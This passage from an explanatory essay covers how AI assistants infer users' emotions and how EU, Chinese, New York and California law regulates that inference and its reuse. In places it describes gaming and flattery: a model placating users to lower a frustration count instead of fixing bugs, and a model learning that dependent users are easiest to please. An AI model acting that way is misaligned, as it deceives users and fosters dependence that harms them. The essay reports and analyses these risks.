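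The blogs' mistake would be easy to make, because Claude reads the whole message and "this sucks" can affect its reply without any detector. A user who swore and saw the reply change couldn't tell whether a detector had caused it.

A crude detector can be good enough for measuring a product and still be useless for deciding how to treat a person. Suppose it catches only 10% of frustrated messages and falsely flags 0.1% of the others. If 5% of a million messages are frustrated, it flags 5,000 of those and 950 others, or 5,950 in total. If a bad release raises frustration to 8%, it flags 8,920. The company would notice the jump, even though the detector still misses nine frustrated messages out of ten. (This works only if people's swearing habits stay the same.)

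If the assistant checked its work twice whenever the detector flagged a message, most frustrated users would get no extra check, and people who swear would get better service than people who complain politely. Errors that are spread over a million messages in the overall count would then affect particular users. The company would therefore need better evidence that the detector is accurate, and a reason to think that the extra check helps the users whose messages are flagged.

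Training on the count would need another justification. Claude can lower the count either by fixing more bugs or by placating people whose bugs remain, so a developer who rewarded a lower count could repeat the mistake OpenAI made with thumbs-up ratings.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Scientific American that how a company uses such information is "a separate governance question" from how it makes the prediction. She warned that a signal collected for one purpose can move into other parts of a product without users' knowledge. Europe's general data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars them from using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A company that told users it was measuring product quality couldn't assume that this also covered profiling their moods.

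### The EU and emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. The words of a typed message normally don't qualify. So the definition probably doesn't cover an assistant that guesses from the novelist's wording that she is fragile, but it may cover one that analyses her voice for sadness.

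The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions make the same distinction. Under them, the ban covers software that infers emotion from how a person types, but not software that infers it from the content of written text. An employer's system could therefore infer an employee's emotion from the words "I SAID no bullet points" without breaking this particular ban, but not from how hard the employee hit the keys.

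Since 2 February 2025, the ban has covered inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In the Commission's examples, a call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers' anger. A European school probably couldn't use Affective AutoTutor, because the system reads students' faces and body language, but the ban wouldn't cover a tutor that worked only from typed answers.

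Elsewhere the Act permits emotion recognition, with conditions. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use such a system have had to inform the people exposed to it. It is less clear whether this rule applies to a general voice assistant that picks up some anger as a by-product of understanding speech, because the definition depends on the system's purpose. A company could argue that its assistant isn't meant to infer emotion, but that argument would be weak if the company had trained it to respond to tone of voice.

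The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the poor science behind emotion recognition, including its limited reliability and lack of specificity, the same weaknesses Barrett and colleagues found in research on faces. The law is therefore strictest about the signals that current systems read least accurately. That makes sense if the main danger is a wrong guess, but less so if the danger is that an employer learns too much. A manager could have an AI system score employees' moods from their typed messages, probably more accurately than it could from camera footage, without using biometric data.

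Other European law still applies to typed messages. An inferred mood is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, and an inference about someone's mental health may get the GDPR's stronger protection for health data. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika €5 million. They also report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would bring further duties.

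### China's rules on emotional chatbots

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, regulate the relationship between a chatbot and its user, whatever kind of data the chatbot uses. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating in order to provide *continuing* emotional interaction, including by text.

The December 2025 draft did not include the word "continuing", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked at the time whether the rules would cover only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. The final Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, as long as these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A booking bot is therefore excluded, but it is unclear whether a general assistant that someone turns to for comfort every night is too. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces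 Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has translated in full, sets out different responses to different signs:

| What the provider finds | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme emotions | Produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, or a major financial loss | Intervene with help, and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact |
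| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user conspicuously that the content comes from an AI |
| Two hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time |

Only the last of these can be followed without judging the user's state of mind, because it needs just a clock. The rule on contacting someone else requires clear signs, which is sensible because distress detectors often raise false alarms.

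The draft went further. It would have required providers to be able to recognise a user's state and assess their emotions and dependence, and to have a human take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The final version drops both requirements and instead tells providers to identify "safety risks" while protecting privacy, which gives them less reason to rate every user's mood constantly. Still, a provider can't respond to extreme emotions without noticing them, and Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

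The Measures also address flattery. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) says that providers must not "excessively cater to users", make them emotionally dependent or addicted, or damage their relationships with other people. In this English version, excessive catering alone seems to violate the rule. City-Yuwa's translation instead describes catering that leads to dependence and damages the user's relationships. On that reading, telling the novelist once that her book is wonderful would be legal, even if it led to thirty rejections.

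Another provision bars providers from making it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This comes close to regulating a model's training objective, but it may be hard to enforce. A company that rewards a model for pleasing people can say its goal was satisfaction, even if the model learns that dependent users are the easiest to satisfy.

Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases and go up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These amounts are small for a large company. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is probably the more serious threat.

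### New York and California

The American laws require much less inference. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. New York's definition of emotion recognition expressly includes emotional signals in text, unlike the EU's.

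California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including users' personal information.

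Xin Yanyan (2026) compares these laws with the Chinese draft in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, and argues that American lawmakers let users decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extremes such as suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese drafters assume that users are vulnerable and try to protect their wider social lives. This is broadly right, although the American reminders also apply to people who are in no danger.

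The narrower approach has a practical advantage for privacy, because a duty to notice dependence gives a company more reason to keep detailed records of users' private lives than a duty to respond to suicidal messages does. Suicidal intent can show in a single message, but dependence usually can't. To distinguish a dependent user from someone who had one long, bad evening, the company needs to know how often the person comes back, how long they stay, and perhaps whether they have stopped seeing friends.

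### Required to notice, forbidden to reuse

These laws don't flatly contradict each other, because the EU's workplace and school ban has an exception for safety and doesn't cover the content of typed messages, where a companion chatbot would usually look for suicidal intent. But they put developers under opposing pressures. The easiest way to protect privacy is never to infer how a user feels, and a company that does this may miss someone in danger.

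Developers can reduce the conflict by limiting what they store after the assistant infers how a user feels. The assistant can respond to signs of danger during the conversation without adding "depressed" to the user's permanent profile. The law still requires some records, such as network logs in China and a count of referrals in California, but providers can count referrals without recording who was upset and why.

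China's Measures also restrict how providers reuse interaction data. Providers need a user's explicit consent to give this data to third parties, unless another law allows it. They must also let users copy and delete their chat history. To train models on interaction data that count as sensitive personal information, providers generally need *separate consent*, which is agreement to that particular use. 段 and colleagues point out that companies that now train on chats unless users opt out may have to change their practice. The draft required separate consent for training on any interaction data, not only sensitive personal information.

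Separate consent matters because a user can want one use and reject another. If the novelist writes "I'm done" after a harsh review, she may be glad that the assistant asks whether she is safe. That doesn't mean she has agreed to let the company use the conversation to train its next model, or to learn which users are most likely to return when they are lonely.
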